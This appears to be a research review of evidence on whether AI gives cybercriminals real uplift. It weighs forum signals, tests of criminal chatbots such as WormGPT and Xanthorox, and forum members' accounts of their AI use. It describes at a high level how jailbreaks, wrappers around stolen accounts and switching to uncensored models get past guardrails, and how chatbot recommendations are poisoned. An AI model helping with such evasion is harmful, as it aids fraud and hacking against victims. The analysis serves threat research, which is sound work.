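| Archive of demonstration code | 799 | 74 | 24% | 5.9% | 4.1 |
| Paid reporting scheme | 824 | 95 | 31% | 5.9% | 5.2 |
| Forums and marketplaces | 378 | 52 | 17% | 2.7% | 6.4 |

A forum or marketplace mention was the strongest sign of the three, but it covered the fewest attacked flaws. It overlapped little with the reporting scheme, so an analyst who already followed the scheme and added forums would have found another 45 attacked flaws and raised 311 more false alarms. About 13% of the extra alarms would have been right, compared with a base rate of 2.4%. But these figures overstate the forums' value as a warning, because they include mentions made after the attack.

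Late evidence can badly distort such tests, because an attack itself produces news, code and discussion. In *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) set a decision date for each flaw and let their model use only evidence that was public by then. When they removed this restriction and also mixed older and newer flaws, the model appeared to find 8.5 times as many future attacks.

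The restricted test covered 12,012 flaws, of which 457 were on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. When the researchers ranked the flaws by severity alone, the 50 ranked as riskiest included 1.0% of the flaws that attackers first used after the decision date. Adding written evidence raised this to 2.6%, a large relative gain but at most seven more flaws. Counting all 457 exploited flaws, the share in the top 50 rose only from 4.2% to 4.4%, or by about one flaw.

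The written evidence in this test included official advisories, published attack code, software fixes and HackerSignal's community posts. Alpay and Alpay did not test the posts separately, so the posts may have contributed most of the gain or none of it. Adding the EPSS forecast raised the share to 6.8%. The researchers excluded EPSS from their main model because they considered it too close to the outcome they wanted to predict, but a company choosing which flaws to fix can look it up. EPSS also keeps adding new public data. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that version 5 includes measures of a flaw's popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

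Forum posts therefore probably add something to public data, mostly by helping analysts rank flaws that are already under discussion. The evidence that they give much earlier warning is weak. The most direct test would compare a current public forecast with the same forecast plus forum posts written before the attack, but no test described here does so.

### What silence is worth

Analysts also draw conclusions from what forum members do not discuss. In Almukaynizi's data, 12,220 flaws had no forum or marketplace mention, and attackers used 254 of them, or 2.1%. The rate for all flaws was 2.4%, so unmentioned flaws were only slightly less likely than average to be attacked. The difference was small because 83% of the attacked flaws had no mention.

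The same reasoning applies to AI uplift, but the numbers have to be assumed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is giving fraudsters real uplift with a certain task. If AI is not giving them real uplift, there is a 90% chance that the forums contain no credible report of it, and a 10% chance that they contain boasts or mistakes that look credible. The analyst searches and finds no credible report.

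The conclusion depends on how often people who gain from AI keep quiet, which some have good reason to do. If there is a 60% chance of silence when the uplift is real, the likelihood ratio is 60/90, or about 0.67. The odds then fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, and the probability falls from 20% to about 14%. If the chance of silence is only 10%, the ratio is 10/90, or about 0.11, and the probability falls to about 3%.

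Two analysts could therefore read the same empty search results and reach very different conclusions, both with correct arithmetic, because they disagree about how secretive successful offenders are. Reading more forum posts may not settle that disagreement. If silence is 90% likely whether or not there has been uplift, it doesn't change the estimate. If successful offenders are even quieter than that, silence slightly raises the probability of uplift.

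The same assumptions determine how strong a credible report is as evidence. If there is a 60% chance of silence when uplift is real, there is a 40% chance of a report, compared with 10% when there is no uplift. The likelihood ratio is 4, and a report raises the probability of uplift from 20% to 50%. If the chance of silence is only 10%, the ratio is 9 and a report raises the probability to 69%. An analyst who dismisses silence because offenders are secretive should therefore also treat each report as weaker evidence than it would be in a talkative community, because secretive offenders are less likely to report real uplift.

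Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a probability of 20% to 50%, and a second, independent report with the same ratio would raise it to 80%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 50%. Likewise, ten posts about one news story may provide no more evidence than the story itself.

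### What does not carry over to AI uplift

The formulas work for any kind of warning, but the rates measured for software flaws cannot simply be applied to AI. Researchers can use a CVE number to connect a forum post, a public description and an attack on the same flaw, but a new way of using AI for fraud has no such number. Forum members may describe it in slang, sellers may give it several names, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. HackerSignal's poor results with hidden CVE numbers suggest how hard it is to make those connections from the text alone.

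The list of published flaws also includes thousands that attackers never used, so analysts can calculate a false positive rate. Nobody has a comparable list of AI methods that forum members discussed but that never caused harm. An analyst who looks back only at methods that caused harm can count the warnings that came true, but not the false alarms.

A reliable estimate also needs many cases. Almukaynizi had 306 attacked flaws from two years, but the main test included only four forum-mentioned flaws. There may be only a handful of well-documented cases of serious AI uplift. If forum talk had preceded nine out of ten such cases, the measured true positive rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. Old cases may also be a poor guide to new ones because AI tools change quickly.

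AI uplift is also harder to define as an outcome than an attack on a software flaw. Attackers either use a flaw or they don't, while uplift is a matter of degree. A police report that a fraudster used a chatbot would not show how much the chatbot helped. Even for software flaws, the record of attacks is incomplete. More than 84% of the attacked flaws in Almukaynizi's data affected Microsoft products, compared with less than 16% of all published flaws, partly because Symantec's records covered those products well. Some apparent false alarms may have been real attacks that Symantec missed.

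Analysts can still borrow the method. They can write down in advance which AI-enabled harm they expect, by what date, how likely they think it is and which posts they are relying on. They can then compare their forecasts with those of someone who had only news reports and model release dates. Collecting enough forecasts to estimate error rates with any confidence would take years, and the results would still depend on how good the records of harm were.

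## Criminal AI products: what was advertised and what worked

Adverts for chatbots built for crime drew heavy press coverage in the summer of 2023, and sellers have kept posting them since. Without corroboration, an advert is weak evidence of uplift, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a seller can write the same advert whether or not the tool works.

The evidence about a product can be ranked by strength. The weakest is an advertisement, which shows only that someone hopes to make a sale. Next is a demonstration, such as a video or sample output, which shows a result, but the seller chose it and may have made it with another tool. An independent review is stronger because it comes from someone who has used the product and does not profit from selling it. Repeat sales are stronger still because they show that customers kept paying after they had a chance to find out whether the product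 worked. The strongest evidence is use in an attack, where an investigator has linked the product to harm done to a victim.

Products don't always go through these stages in order. A fake can sell well for a few weeks, and a private tool can be used in an attack without ever having been advertised. Even when a product reaches the last stage, that doesn't measure how much uplift it gave.

### WormGPT

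In March 2023 a HackForums member announced that a chatbot called WormGPT was in development, and it went on sale that June. *Hype vs. Reality*, a 2023 survey by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, lists the price as €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation. The developer promised privacy and uncensored answers, and said the product was more than a jailbreak for ChatGPT. In an interview with the journalist Brian Krebs, the developer claimed to have trained a version of GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model.

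Commentators warned that tools such as WormGPT would produce "mutating malware", according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* (November 2023). In early August 2023, WormGPT's developer barred some fraud topics, then closed the project a day later, blaming media attention. In the closing post, the developer admitted that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and added that anyone could get results as good or better with a well-known jailbreak.

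Sancho and Ciancaglini still thought that WormGPT was probably the only real custom model mentioned on HackForums. That can be true even if the developer's admission is too, because a retrained open-weight model may do no more for a criminal than a jailbroken ChatGPT. The admission matters for uplift because it implies that customers were paying for something they could have had free. But sellers have a reason to exaggerate a product when they want customers and to play it down when they want less publicity.

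Some customers on HackForums and XSS gave a different explanation for the closure, alleging that the whole project had been a scam. One complained that a paid licence had stopped working. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The last arrived on 12 September 2023, five weeks after the developer said that sales had ended. The researchers also paid for access and never received it. WormGPT made money, but there is almost no evidence of how well it worked, and Sophos could not say whether it had helped in any real attack.

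### The imitators of 2023

On 22 July 2023, while WormGPT was still on sale, a seller on a Telegram channel began advertising an unnamed AI service for $90 a month and claimed it had more than 3,000 successful users. Within days the seller was offering FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT for $90 to $110 a month, and lifetime access to DarkGPT for $200. By August the seller had removed the offers.

Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that any of the four was a new model. Building even one would take a dedicated team months, and this seller claimed to have four without clearly explaining how they differed. The researchers found adverts and demonstration videos but no proof that the products worked. They suspected that the products were wrappers, which pass customers' requests to someone else's model, and that the seller was using stolen accounts for ChatGPT or Google's Bard.

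Sophos searched four forums that autumn and counted ten such products, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. That total overstates the criminal market because it includes HackBot, which its developer aimed at security researchers, and PrivateGPT, for which Sophos saw no sign of criminal intent.

Forum members were often more skeptical than journalists. When a seller on XSS offered XXXGPT for $90 a month, one member asked whether it was just a jailbreak prompt, and another tried the demonstration and found that it still refused requests. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, was better received. One reviewer thought it was inaccurate and unable to write complex malware, but possibly worth buying to play with. Another tester's comments suggested that it needed an OpenAI access key, so it was probably a wrapper around an OpenAI model. Sancho and Ciancaglini noted that a wrapper could still be a bargain at that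 price if it came with working jailbreaks and an account that police could not trace to the buyer.

Lin and colleagues later tested XXXGPT and found that the doubters were right. An analyst can therefore learn more from the replies under an advert than from the advert itself, although sellers can fake praise and rivals can fake complaints.

A year later Sophos repeated its search and found only three new products, as it reported in *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*. Forum staff said that the link for Ev1L-AI did not work, NanoGPT was unfinished, and HackerGPT was a public project that one member called no different from ordinary ChatGPT. Sellers had meanwhile begun adding AI to a few existing products, such as programs for sending spam. The old brand names lasted longer than the original products. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from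 three forums and found 32 about uncensored models, 20 of which promoted applications such as WormGPT and NanoGPT.

### What researchers got when they paid

Lin and colleagues made the most thorough check of the early market. They collected 13,353 listings posted on nine forums and marketplaces between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 adverts for 14 criminal AI services. They also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. The services and projects together came to 212 products.

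The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three of their ten purchases failed because the sellers took the money and sent nothing. These included WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two best-known names. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well it performed, and refused to deal with them.

The researchers examined source code, hosting pages and network traffic to find out which models the products ran on. For three services that hid their model, they trained a program on 15,114 sample answers to recognise the writing of six candidate models. Across the 212 products, they identified eight underlying models, none of them created by criminals. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and the other two were open-weight models with few or no restrictions.

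The researchers then gave each service 31 requests from the sellers' demonstrations, three times each. The table shows how often a request for malicious code produced code that would compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into a runnable program.

| Service | Price | Code answers that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% |
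| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% |

Price was a poor indicator of quality. Because a program can compile without doing anything useful, two security professionals examined 30 that had compiled and evaded antivirus software. They judged 26 malicious and four harmless.

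The services did much worse when asked to attack particular software. They produced 22 programs that compiled and were meant to exploit two published flaws, but none worked when the researchers ran them against the real product. Many only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. When the researchers tried these and 17 similar programs on training software full of deliberate weaknesses, seven succeeded, so some services could write textbook attacks.

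The services' phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, were no better than older human-written ones. In a survey of 83 American adults, participants recognised 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of real phishing emails from before ChatGPT. They recognised 73% of the services' fake websites, compared with 58% of older ones. But the researchers had removed sender addresses and links, which people normally use as clues, and participants also mistook more than a third of the harmless emails for phishing.

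These tests measured what the products could produce, not how much uplift they gave.

The study also shows that adverts can stay up after their products stop working, so an analyst who counts only adverts can miss the failures. Twenty-four of the 25 adverts were still up in March 2024, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models they depended on.

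### Mainstream models under criminal labels

By the end of 2025, new brands were appearing less often, and a few established sellers had lasted. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found no home-grown models running on criminals' own machines. Most sellers offered jailbroken access to commercial models. They examined Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service whose operator claimed to run an uncensored model on local hardware. Their tests strongly suggested that it sent requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's. KawaiiGPT, a free program, also relied on commercial models.

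Beginners still buy criminal AI products because of how they are labelled. In December 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) that sellers were passing off ordinary models as special hacking AI. Experts told the newspaper that buyers were overpaying for these models, which were safe.

Learning that a criminal product is only an unrestricted public model is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, when public models were weak. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged Xanthorox more powerful than any uncensored model a customer could download because it drew on Google's technology. In *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), researchers told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models. A wrapper that adds nothing can therefore become more dangerous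 whenever the model behind it improves. But if the same model is available elsewhere at the same price, the uplift comes from the model, and the criminal product adds only convenience or anonymity.

### What the 2026 reports saw, tested and traced

The companies that describe this market also sell protection against it. Trellix, for example, recommends its own AI defence product at the end of its report. This commercial interest is a reason to check what each company did before accepting its conclusions, but it doesn't make the findings false. Sophos has the same interest and has often been sceptical.

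Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market of wrappers, Telegram chatbots, open-weight models and stolen accounts. It shows sellers' websites and price lists, and concludes that newer products called WormGPT share no code with the original. It warns that independent evidence about GhostGPT is limited and that Xanthorox's claims should be treated with caution. It calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy that helps beginners run convincing frauds, but doesn't support this with a test of the product, sales records or a named victim.

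Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) calls the products it found "operational". One of them, APEX AI, supposedly produces a complete plan for a ransomware attack from the name of a target's website. Trellix saw a sample plan in the advert and interest from buyers within a day, but could not verify that the tool performs consistently. A possibly related seller on Exploit offered a $100-a-month service called APEX-AI and released a program that the service had supposedly written to exploit a known flaw. Like WormGPT's developer, this seller conceded that the product was ordinary AI, with "no magic". Sophos' *AI in the underground* adds that the seller had good feedback and some complaints, which appeared to have been resolved. Sophos did not validate the tool's claimed abilities.

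Trellix also found MessiahGPT, which starts at $8 a month and offers 50 free queries. The seller claims to have trained it from scratch without guardrails. Trellix repeats the claim that it is more than a jailbreak of an existing model, but says that outsiders cannot verify the technical claims. Outsiders can at least investigate them, as Lin and colleagues did with hidden models in 2023 and Trend Micro did with Xanthorox, but Trellix reports no such test.

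Trellix's best evidence of continuing trade concerns a crypter, a program that disguises malware from antivirus software. Over five weeks, Trellix saw updates, a public review, a dispute over customer support and a discussion of new features. The seller also reportedly turned away files that the service could not disguise. This suggests the service has real customers, but it doesn't show that the disguises work as advertised or that the AI component improves them.

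In a June 2026 talk, Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a similar market (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*). Her team had studied Telegram channels, forums and marketplaces. She showed a tool whose seller claimed a 92% success rate at defeating online identity checks, and said criminals were looking for pirated copies. She also described an AI call centre for fraud that worked in 25 languages. The search for pirated copies suggests demand, but in Muncaster's account Kaiser cites no test of either tool and no victim.

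Bitsight, another security company, followed 16 forums from February to August 2026. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one product it found, an AI agent called MONST3R-AI that searches lists of computers for weaknesses. The seller provides no model. Customers supply stolen access keys, so the keys' owners pay for the searches. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight could not verify this but argued that the tool would be effective even if only a small share were accurate. That depends on how serious the findings are, since scanners also report trivial faults, and on whether an ordinary scanner might have found the same ones.

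Similar agents may add less than their adverts suggest. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found that most products advertised as automating a whole attack were based on open-source platforms for legitimate security testing. It acknowledged that such platforms can automate the attack cycle when combined with specialised software.

### Stolen access

The strongest evidence of a working trade is for resold access to mainstream AI. Kaiser said that stolen and jailbroken AI services made up most of the offers Halcyon saw, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Trellix found a buyer on Exploit who used an automated system to purchase Claude session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The buyer paid $0.50 to $35 for each, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance remained. Because they bought in bulk at graded prices, they probably expected to use or resell the access.

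There is also evidence from outside the forums that such goods exist. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined stolen data released on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of login sessions that were still valid.

The people and companies that own these accounts are victims of theft, however the accounts are used. Some buyers may have used them for fraud or hacking, and others may have just wanted a cheap subscription. Rising sales of stolen accounts would therefore be good evidence that criminals want AI, but much weaker evidence that AI makes them more dangerous.

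### Where the products stand

| Product | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DarkBARD, DarkBERT, GhostGPT | Advertisement | No independent proof that they worked |
| Halcyon's identity-check tool | Advertisement, with reported demand for pirated copies | The success rate is the seller's |
| FraudGPT (2023) | Demonstration videos | Lin and colleagues paid and received nothing |
| APEX AI, MONST3R-AI | Demonstration | The sellers supplied the results |
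| MessiahGPT | Demonstration on a live website | Trellix reports no test |
| The nine services in the table above | Independent review | Their attacks on real software failed |
| Xanthorox | Independent review | The claim of a local model appears false |
| WormGPT (2023) | Sales, with 84 traced payments | No independent test, and some buyers received nothing |
| Later WormGPT copies | Sales, suggested by a data breach | Nobody knows how many customers returned |
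| The crypter | Signs of repeat sales | Nobody has shown what the AI adds |
| Resold accounts and keys | Repeat sales | The buyers' purposes are mostly unknown |

According to Pogorelec, the 2026 breach in the table exposed the details of about 19,000 users of a service called WormGPT, including payment data and subscription levels. This suggests that the name attracted far more people than the 84 payments of 2023 indicate, though some of the 19,000 may never have paid.

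None of these reports traces a product to a particular victim, which would put it on the top rung, but investigators usually can't tell which chatbot wrote a fraudulent email. They have a better chance with malware that contacts an AI model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found such a program, LameHug, in an attack on state agencies. It attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group possibly linked to the Russian army, and not to a forum seller.

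Even a sample of malware can give a false impression of how criminals use AI. A month later, researchers at the security company ESET found ransomware that used an AI model to write its own code, but it matched a prototype that academics at New York University had built for a research paper.

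## What forum members say they use AI for

Forum members who describe using AI mostly mean the same chatbots and coding tools that everyone else uses. In two academic studies, Hughes and colleagues read posts made on open forums between November 2022 and July 2026, and Dupont and colleagues read posts made on open and vetted forums in the first seven months of 2025. Both studies found plenty of interest in AI, a lot of disappointment, and more promising uses in fraud than in hacking. Several security companies have since reported that criminals use AI every day. These reports conflict with the studies less than they seem to, because people can use a tool every day without gaining new abilities.

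### How the researchers chose their posts

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, which holds more than 100 million posts, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", a phrase for having an AI model write a program from plain-language requests with little attention to the code. They included every thread with at least one matching post. The search returned 808,526 threads, most of them older than ChatGPT. Removing those left 97,895, started between November 2022 and December 2025.

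A topic model, software that groups similar texts, sorted these threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. The researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 at random across the topics. An AI model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 as discussions of AI coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random threads were essential because the AI-picked ones made AI coding look far more common than it was. The researchers later added posts up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for this update.

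Dupont and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. They typed a question about malicious uses of AI into Flare's search tool and got 12,707 threads. After checking a summary of each, they kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. They left out threads about AI-generated sexual images, threads about crypto-trading bots (which looked like attempts to cheat other members) and long lists of free AI tools. The 163 threads therefore don't show how much forum members talk about AI, and they under-represent the low end of the market. Their advantage is that they give access to the vetted forums XSS and Exploit, where 73 of them were posted.

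The researchers also rated the technical skill shown in each thread. They rated 39.9% of threads low, meaning that nobody seemed able to do more than use an ordinary chatbot. In the 28.2% rated medium, members could discuss a tool's weaknesses and suggest fixes. In the 31.9% rated high, they seemed able to design and run their own AI systems. These percentages don't show how many offenders are AI experts, because one expert can raise the rating of a thread full of beginners. The researchers also call the ratings subjective.

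### Which tools they talk about

The most common theme in the 163 threads was using mainstream AI for crime, which made up 24.4% of the passages that Dupont and colleagues labelled. About half of those passages discussed jailbreaks. The market for criminal AI products came second, at 22.8%, and worries about AI made up 17.6%.

Members named legal AI products in 61 threads. ChatGPT came up in 32 of these, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. Members hoped open-weight models would offer privacy and fewer refusals, but many thought these models were much weaker than commercial ones. One XSS member said a model on a home computer would never have even 1% of the power of a commercial one.

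The researchers counted 27 criminal products in 50 threads, and only six came up more than twice. WormGPT had 13 mentions, FraudGPT had 9, DarkGPT had 8, and ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT had three each. The count of 27 may be too high, because it includes FlowGPT, a public site where anyone can publish a chatbot. WormGPT was still the most mentioned product two years after its developer closed it, so its rank reflects its fame more than its use.

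### Writing code

In the posts that Hughes and colleagues read, AI helped most clearly with ordinary programming. One member had tried ten scripts for sorting emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these success stories were about legitimate jobs or hobbies. Members who could already program spent less time looking up errors, but they used some of the time they saved to check the AI's work.

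Beginners gained little. Members explained that someone who can't read code won't know which part has broken, and may not know how to ask a chatbot to fix it. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a threat analyst who saw the guide would celebrate and work one hour a day. In the posts up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover new software flaws or make malware substantially better.

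Members of the forums in the other study held similar views. A member of Dread, a forum reachable through Tor, wrote that AI had made it a little easier to write scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge.

Skill brings status on hacking forums, and Hughes and colleagues interpret the claim that only skilled people can use AI well as partly an attempt to protect that status. The Dread member added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". If experienced members understate what beginners can do with AI, a study of posts will underestimate how much beginners gain.

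Outside the forums, researchers at the security group Cisco Talos collected logs from attackers' own machines. AI coding tools often store these logs, which record what the user typed. In *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that the results depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. Novices built malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and the novices could hardly improve them. Advanced users produced what the researchers call "astonishing capabilities".

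The logs support the forum finding about skill without relying on anyone's opinion of their own work. But they suggest that skilled attackers may gain more than the modest time savings that forum members describe. Novices who went from no program to a crude one did more than they could have unaided, but this is less clearly uplift, since they could have downloaded something better. The logs are also a biased sample, because they come from attackers who failed to hide them.

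### Fraud, spam and bots

Hughes and colleagues found the most practical use of AI in frauds and small money-making schemes that members had already been automating for years. Each attempt earns very little, so a tool that produces more text or pictures is useful even if the quality is mediocre. Members used AI for marketing copy, logos, social media accounts and e-books. A typical scheme made a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of manual work. Readers who followed one guide to selling AI-written e-books had to copy text in and out of a document editor, correct mistakes and make the result sound human.

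Romance fraud was another common use, along with a related trade in which sellers pose as someone else in paid sexual chats. Some members wanted to keep more conversations going at once, while others wanted to deceive a few victims more convincingly or pass identity checks when opening fake accounts. In early 2025 one member claimed to answer customers with a cloned voice in real time and to appear on video with a false face for the most suspicious ones. Others doubted that many people could profit from such businesses. One predicted that if 5,000 members copied a business built around an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

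AI also made these frauds harder. Members complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for company instead, and that potential victims had become more suspicious of anyone who seemed automated. Some advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more. An analyst who counted only the posts about new AI methods would miss this effect, which tends to reduce losses.

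The study's best candidate for real uplift is the use of AI to disguise fake accounts. Websites detect these accounts partly by their repeated wording and regular timing. Members who ran many accounts already knew how to vary both, and the researchers found good evidence that they had added AI to these methods, though the work still took considerable human effort. Some members also tried to influence what chatbots recommend by planting material on sites that chatbots draw on. One said that more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on a certain subject were his own, but that this had brought him no visitors.

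Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied discussed using AI to rehearse frauds on particular organisations, to prompt call-centre staff with persuasive arguments, and to vary the wording of spam. Many of these were plans or offers of service, so they are evidence of what members wanted. In its 2026 analysis, Sophos saw adverts and favourable reviews for realistic voice bots, but judged that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to the tools they use to deceive people.

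### Do guardrails get in the way?

Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails were making large-scale misuse harder. Forum members shared jailbreaks easily at first, but from late 2024 they complained that new ones were difficult to find and usually stopped working within days. Many turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which don't change once downloaded, but found those models slower and less useful. By 2026 the jailbreaks that members exchanged had become more elaborate. The researchers are generally critical of the AI industry, which is a reason to take their conclusion about guardrails seriously. They call it possibly counter-intuitive for a paper like theirs.

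Logs from attackers' machines suggest the opposite. Biasini reports that guardrails gave little protection and that most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. When one model refused, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

The two findings come from different groups of people. People have no reason to ask a forum for a jailbreak if a chatbot accepts their request, so forum posts over-represent people whom guardrails have stopped. Logs over-represent people who got through, because those who give up after a refusal leave a short log or none. Models can also refuse an openly criminal request more easily than one that looks like ordinary security testing, so guardrails could be discouraging many beginners while barely slowing skilled attackers. Neither source shows how many people gave up on a crime because a model refused to help.

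What members say they use AI for may also be changing as open-weight models improve. Pogorelec reports that mentions of these models rose sharply on the forums Bitsight followed in 2026, and that members of Chinese- and Russian-language boards now rank them by how readily they comply with requests. One reseller offered the Chinese model GLM for less than a twentieth of the official price of processing text. Complaints from 2025 about weak models on home computers may not apply to people who can rent much stronger ones cheaply.

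### AI coding becomes ordinary in 2026

Hughes and colleagues found that members took up Claude in large numbers from January 2026 and used it mostly for the general programming that any online business needs, such as websites and scripts. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Complaints about unmaintainable programs became more common, as did frauds against other members, often by people pretending to sell access to Claude.

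Members did not become noticeably richer. A typical post announced finished software and complained that nobody would buy it. In one discussion of personal finances, members mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. The researchers describe AI coding as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". If everyone can produce the same product faster, its price falls and the seller may gain nothing, even though the tool works.

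The evidence for this period is weaker than for the earlier one. An AI model selected 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read for the update, and the first round showed that such a selection exaggerates AI coding and misses other uses. The rise is probably real, because the number of threads mentioning Claude also climbed quickly across the whole collection in early 2026. But the update is a weak basis for conclusions about anything other than coding.

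Bitsight's counts, which Pogorelec reports, show how the number of mentions changed between February and August 2026.

| Subject | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Up by about three-quarters |
| AI agents and related subjects | Up 67% |
| AI overall | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

Mentions of vibe coding more than doubled, though members of elite forums use the phrase as an insult. Bitsight also found two posts that come closer to showing new ability than anything in the academic studies. In one, a member showed an AI agent finding a software flaw and drafting a plan to exploit it. In the other, a member broke into a company's account with Notion, an online workspace, using an agent that controls a web browser. A skilled person could have done both without AI, so the posts may show a gain in speed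 more than in ability. Still, Hughes and colleagues looked for accounts like these in the posts up to 2025 and found none.

The ransomware figure shows why analysts shouldn't treat forum talk as a measure of activity. Bitsight attributes part of the fall to police takedowns and to members moving into closed channels. Over roughly the same months, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint (2026) recorded a 45% rise in the activity of groups that rent out ransomware. The two companies measured different things, but an analyst with only the forum counts might have concluded that ransomware was declining.

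### Hiring, and fears of lost work

Sophos published its analysis of the forums in the first half of 2026. Its researchers saw members ask one another for help with AI tools, from setting them up to using them in crime. Since the start of the year, they had also seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who could use AI on others' behalf. People known for recruiting programmers and fraudsters were now advertising for prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI models.

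These adverts are relevant to the argument that real gains should create a market for paid help. Hughes and colleagues had found hardly any such market by the end of 2025, but the adverts suggest that one may be forming. An employer who offers wages has more at stake than a member who boasts. Still, the adverts show only that someone expects AI to be worth the money, and legitimate companies have also hired AI specialists before knowing whether it would be.

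Sophos did not validate the tools it saw, and some of them seemed to make work easier more than they added new abilities. One seller advertised an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a program for simulating attacks that criminals also use, with a connection to Claude. Sophos thought the connection mainly made existing work easier to automate. In March 2026, a member with more than four years of good standing announced Leak Bazaar, a market for stolen company data. It supposedly uses machine learning to discard useless files and sort the rest, so buyers can purchase only the parts they want. If that works, it would speed up a tedious part of data theft and extortion without teaching anyone new ways to break into systems.

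Members also worried about losing work, especially in malware development and scripting. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, compares them with employees in legitimate jobs. Members of the open forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were often worried about their own legitimate jobs. Those who worked in web development or software complained that AI had flooded the market with competitors. The researchers think layoffs could push skilled programmers towards crime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on crime. Tests of how much a chatbot helps an offender would not detect any resulting rise in harm.

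Forum members' fear of losing work is weak evidence that AI can do the work, because the fear can come from the news. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and combine software flaws on its own. Established forum members debated what this would mean for them, though they had no access to the model. Falling prices are better evidence. Members of open forums reported in 2026 that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. Customers doing the work themselves with AI would explain both changes, but so would an influx of new sellers.

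### Routine use and new ability

After reading the 2026 posts, Hughes and colleagues repeated their earlier advice, "don't panic". They had first described two extreme outcomes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, AI agents would package the work of a whole criminal gang into a product that one person could run. In "vibercrime", coding assistants would make it easier to start in crime but leave its business models mostly unchanged. They found traces of both, in a less dramatic form. Offenders had mostly fitted AI into what they were already doing, and by mid-2026 there was no evidence that it had fundamentally changed the hacking side of cybercrime.

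The advice in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* was "don't panic yet". According to the statement, criminals were struggling to adopt AI and getting no real benefit from it. The university issued it before the researchers added the posts from 2026, and it fits the earlier period better. It also warns of a more immediate risk: businesses and ordinary people are taking up AI systems with weak security, which criminals need little skill to attack.

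Security companies describe the same year very differently. Flashpoint announced in August that criminals were "operationalizing AI at unprecedented scale" and counted more than 22 million illicit discussions of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), Flashpoint's analysts concluded that criminals were well past experimenting. The news site Regions.ru reported that the Russian company RED Security had examined more than 700,000 forum adverts and found that demand for AI tools for attacks and fraud had grown about fivefold in the year to October 2026. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

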